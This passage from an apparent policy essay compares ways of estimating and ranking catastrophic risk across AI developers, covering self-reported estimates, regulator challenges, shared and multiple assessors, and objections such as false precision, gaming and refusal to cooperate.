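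| Several assessors who each cover every developer | Varied, and partly visible in their disagreements | Hardest to arrange | High, and readers can check it | Months, if they work in parallel | Highest |

Developers could report their own estimates on a common form that specifies the harm, the period, the date and the routes to harm, and asks for a range of probabilities. OpenAI (2026) took a small step in this direction in May by publishing a document that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. Common definitions would end confusion over what "low" means, but developers A and B would still report 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2,500.

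The developers could also estimate the risk from one shared, openly available model, much as several banks estimated the default risk of the same borrower. Suppose B's estimate for that model is 2.5 times lower than A's. A reader could then multiply B's estimate for its own model by 2.5 to get 1 in 1,000, which is correctly twice A's figure of 1 in 2,000. But developers have less reason to understate the risk from someone else's model, so the correction may be too small.

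**Self-estimates challenged by a regulator.** The regulator can get the order right by removing only part of the bias. If its questions remove half of each developer's bias on the log scale, A understates its risk by a factor of 1.4 and B by 2.2, so they report about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 1,100. The order is correct, but B looks only 1.3 times as dangerous as A instead of twice as dangerous.

Challenging a developer's estimate is quicker than making a new one, because the developer has already done the first draft. But a developer with more lawyers and technical staff may be able to resist more of the challenges, which would leave more bias in its figures.

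A comparison between two developers is fair only if the same assessor covers both. Central assignment and payment, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from picking lenient assessors, but random assignment could still give developer A a strict assessor and developer B a lenient one. B would then look safer than it should, even though nobody had favoured it.

A single team that spent 11 weeks at each of four companies would need 44 weeks, and its first estimate would be badly out of date by the end. Four teams could work at once, but they would have to use the same method and exchange staff to keep their judgements consistent.

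The closest precedent is METR's pilot with four companies, in which METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose, and a central body could set them.

A single assessor that overlooks a route to harm will overlook it at every developer, so its estimates will be consistent with each other but wrong.

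When several assessors estimate the risk from the same developer, one may notice what another missed. Publishing every estimate also prevents developers from shopping for the most favorable one. Each assessor should cover every developer, because some assessors are more pessimistic than others. Suppose one assessor puts the risk at 1 in 3,000 for developer A and 1 in 1,500 for developer B, while a more pessimistic one puts it at 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Both find B twice as dangerous as A. If the first had covered only A and the second only B, B would have looked 30 times as dangerous.

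The main difficulty is access, since each additional team increases the chance of a leak. The cost would also multiply, and qualified people are scarce. A cheaper version would have one assessor assess every developer and a second repeat only the parts that most affect the developers' ranking.

### Should anyone publish a ranking?

One objection to comparing developers by number is false precision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.31. In July 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28 and dropped to a C, although a change of 0.03 could easily come from one reviewer grading slightly more harshly. Estimates of catastrophic risk would be much less certain than these grades.

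Assessors could avoid most of this by giving ranges and not ranking developers whose ranges largely overlap. They might then be able to say only that one developer is clearly worse than the rest, but that would still be useful.

Developers would also try to game the measure. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted the best provision from any competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. That would be a real improvement if the company followed its new policy. But xAI released Grok 4 without the usual technical document, despite having promised to share test results. Its final policy also left out capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. This doesn't show why xAI removed them, but it shows the danger of letting developers control the measure.

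A measure based on secret tests and unannounced re-checks would be harder to game than one based on documents. Some gaming might even be useful, because safeguards that a developer strengthens only to improve its ranking are still harder to break.

The Institute hopes that comparisons will push companies to improve by putting their reputations at stake. There isn't much sign of this in its own results. Of the eight companies it graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, seven scored lower the second time and only Meta improved. The Institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The companies might also have done worse without the index.

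I think the most serious objection is that developers may stop cooperating.

A company that expects to come last has good reason to refuse access, and the assessor then knows least about the developer that may matter most. Five companies still answered the Institute's survey in 2026 despite years of mediocre results, but answering a survey is a much smaller concession than letting outsiders read internal records.

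This objection is strongest where access is voluntary. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and fine companies, so a developer on the European market can't simply withdraw. Where no such power exists, an assessor could publicly name companies that refuse access and give them a wider risk range with a higher upper end.

An assessor could also give the comparison to regulators without publishing it. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors only needs to know that B is probably more dangerous than A, and a confidential ranking would embarrass B less. But customers, investors and the public would learn nothing, and they couldn't tell whether the regulator had acted on the comparison.
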